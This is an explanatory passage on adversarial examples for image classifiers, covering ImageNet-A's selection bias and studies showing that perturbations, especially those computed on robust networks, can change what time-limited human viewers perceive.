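The way the pictures are selected also limits what a score on such a collection can show. The network used to select them gets every one wrong, because only its errors were kept. Another network with the same overall accuracy but unrelated errors would do about as well on the correctly labelled pictures as on ordinary ones. A high score on ImageNet-A therefore shows that a model avoids many of an older network's errors, but an attacker could still build a different collection from the new model's own errors.

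### When perturbations change what people see

All these checks assume that people can reliably identify the true label. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether adversarial changes can also influence people. They computed perturbations against ten networks at once, after adding a layer that blurs the edges of the picture as the eye does. In the main condition, each pixel value changed by up to 32/255, which is enough to notice. The 38 participants saw each image for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random patterns, and then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

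Visible noise could lower accuracy just by degrading the image, so one control condition used the same perturbation turned upside down. In another condition, the perturbations were slightly larger, up to 40/255, and neither available answer was correct. For example, people might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". Elsayed and colleagues report that the perturbations influenced people's choices. They assumed that someone with unlimited time would still see the original class, so on their account o(x') = y holds in that case but can fail when viewing time is short.

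The effect is much larger if the perturbation comes from a robust network. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed people images for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. The perturbations had an L2 norm of at most 30, or about 20/255 per value if spread evenly. Those computed on an ordinary ResNet-50 had almost no effect on people. When they were computed on a ResNet-50 trained to resist perturbations with an L2 norm of 3, people failed to choose the original animal about 90% of the time.

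That figure is weak evidence on its own, because the task had no option to reject the image. People who couldn't recognise anything and guessed among the nine answers would miss the original 89% of the time. The targeted version is better evidence. When the perturbation targeted one animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Blending in a real picture of the target animal at the same L2 size had no such effect.

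A slightly longer look doesn't seem to remove the effect. Gaziv and colleagues found that the loss of the original label hardly depended on viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds. Even 800 milliseconds is far shorter than an unhurried look. Whether that matters depends on the attack, because the attack determines which viewer counts as the oracle. For a doctored stop sign, the oracle is a driver who glances at it, while a moderator checking a suspicious upload can take as long as necessary.

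An L2 budget of 30 therefore can't guarantee that an image's label stays correct, as the goldfinch replaced by a pineapple showed. Still, perturbations had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as often as a comparable robust network.

Human label checks matter most for attacks on robust classifiers. Following an ordinary network's gradient mostly produces patterns that mean nothing to people, so the correct label stays the same. As training brings a classifier closer to human vision, its gradient increasingly points towards features of the other class that people can see. If an attack changes a photograph of a dog so that most viewers see a cat, the classifier is right to output "cat", but the attack still counts as a success when scored against the original label.
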